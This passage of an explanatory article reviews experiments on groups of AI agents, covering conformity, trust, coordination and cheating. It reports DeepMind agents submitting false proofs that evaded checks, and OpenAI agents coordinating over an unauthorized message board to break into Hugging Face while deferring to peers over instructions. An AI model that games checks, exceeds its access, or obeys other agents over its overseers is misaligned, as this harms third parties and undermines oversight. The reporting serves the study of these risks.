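Conformity can also keep a group from using what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. Facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favored the better one. After discussion, a majority of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes. The other models managed only 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if each group had tossed a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

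In a separate test, agents made errors by trusting too much. Each agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical could fix this but make it harder for them to accept evidence from a lone group member. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

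Agents can also clash less without working together better. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours and counted how many of their proposed code changes the group adopted. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes, but few were adopted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had most of their changes adopted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that often worked on each other's files and still had most of their changes adopted, but every group, including theirs, produced a bad game.

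The agents coordinated more successfully when they searched open-source software for security flaws. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic judged the cost per flaw to be similar. The forum still allowed agents to build tools and specialize. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

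### Cheating and reporting

Google DeepMind gave a group of 100 agents difficult mathematical statements to prove and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14 per cent submitted false solutions that got around the checks, 62 per cent never noticed the cheating, and about a quarter pushed back against it without being asked.

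Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an answer, so every successful cheat left fewer problems for honest agents. One agent decided that the threat of punishment was probably a bluff, because it had seen others cheat without consequence. Another saw that problems were running out and wrote that it needed to cheat faster.

An agent called prover-beta instead checked the shared library of results, worked out what had happened and warned three other agents. "There is no math!" it wrote. Checking took time it could have spent on its own proofs, and the warning could help every honest agent. Unlike QSZX in the elimination game, prover-beta faced no vote after its accusation.

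Most of the 86 per cent of agents that didn't cheat were unaware of the cheating, so they can't be said to have resisted temptation. Of the 38 per cent that either cheated or pushed back, nearly two-thirds pushed back. That share can't be used to predict how often agents would report cheating elsewhere, because agents in a group affect each other. If the first cheaters had been penalised immediately, later agents would have had no reason to think the threat was a bluff.

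### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI, to examine the agents' behavior. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

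In some of the cases the investigators documented, an agent gave up its own chance of finishing a task to help the group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one that questioned whether an experiment was worth its remaining running time. The experiment would effectively end its run, but the agent went ahead after other agents repeatedly encouraged it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an agent that reasoned "We should obey collective", then tried to delay before giving in.

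Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, gave i24NEWS three possible explanations. Training a model to be agreeable may make it give in when others keep asking. Its training text also contains many stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Some developers train agents together and reward them for a shared result, so an agent may learn to accept a loss that helps the group.

OpenAI's view is closest to the last of these. Anderson reports that the company thinks an important cause was training agents to work as assistants under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents. If so, the agent was treating its peers' requests much like instructions. The Southampton team's prisoner's dilemma programs also gave up points for a chosen winner, but the team had deliberately programmed them to do so.

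The agents may also have given up less than the word "sacrifice" suggests. Mother Jones notes that some of the tests were impossible, and Anderson thinks agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. An agent with little chance of completing its task loses little by ending its run. To measure how much an agent will give up for a group, researchers would have to give it a task it could finish and vary how much of its reward it would lose by helping.

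The same experiment could help distinguish between the explanations. If agreeableness is the cause, ten requests should work better than one. If the cause is training under a coordinator, models without that training should refuse more often. The experiment would also avoid a weakness of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.
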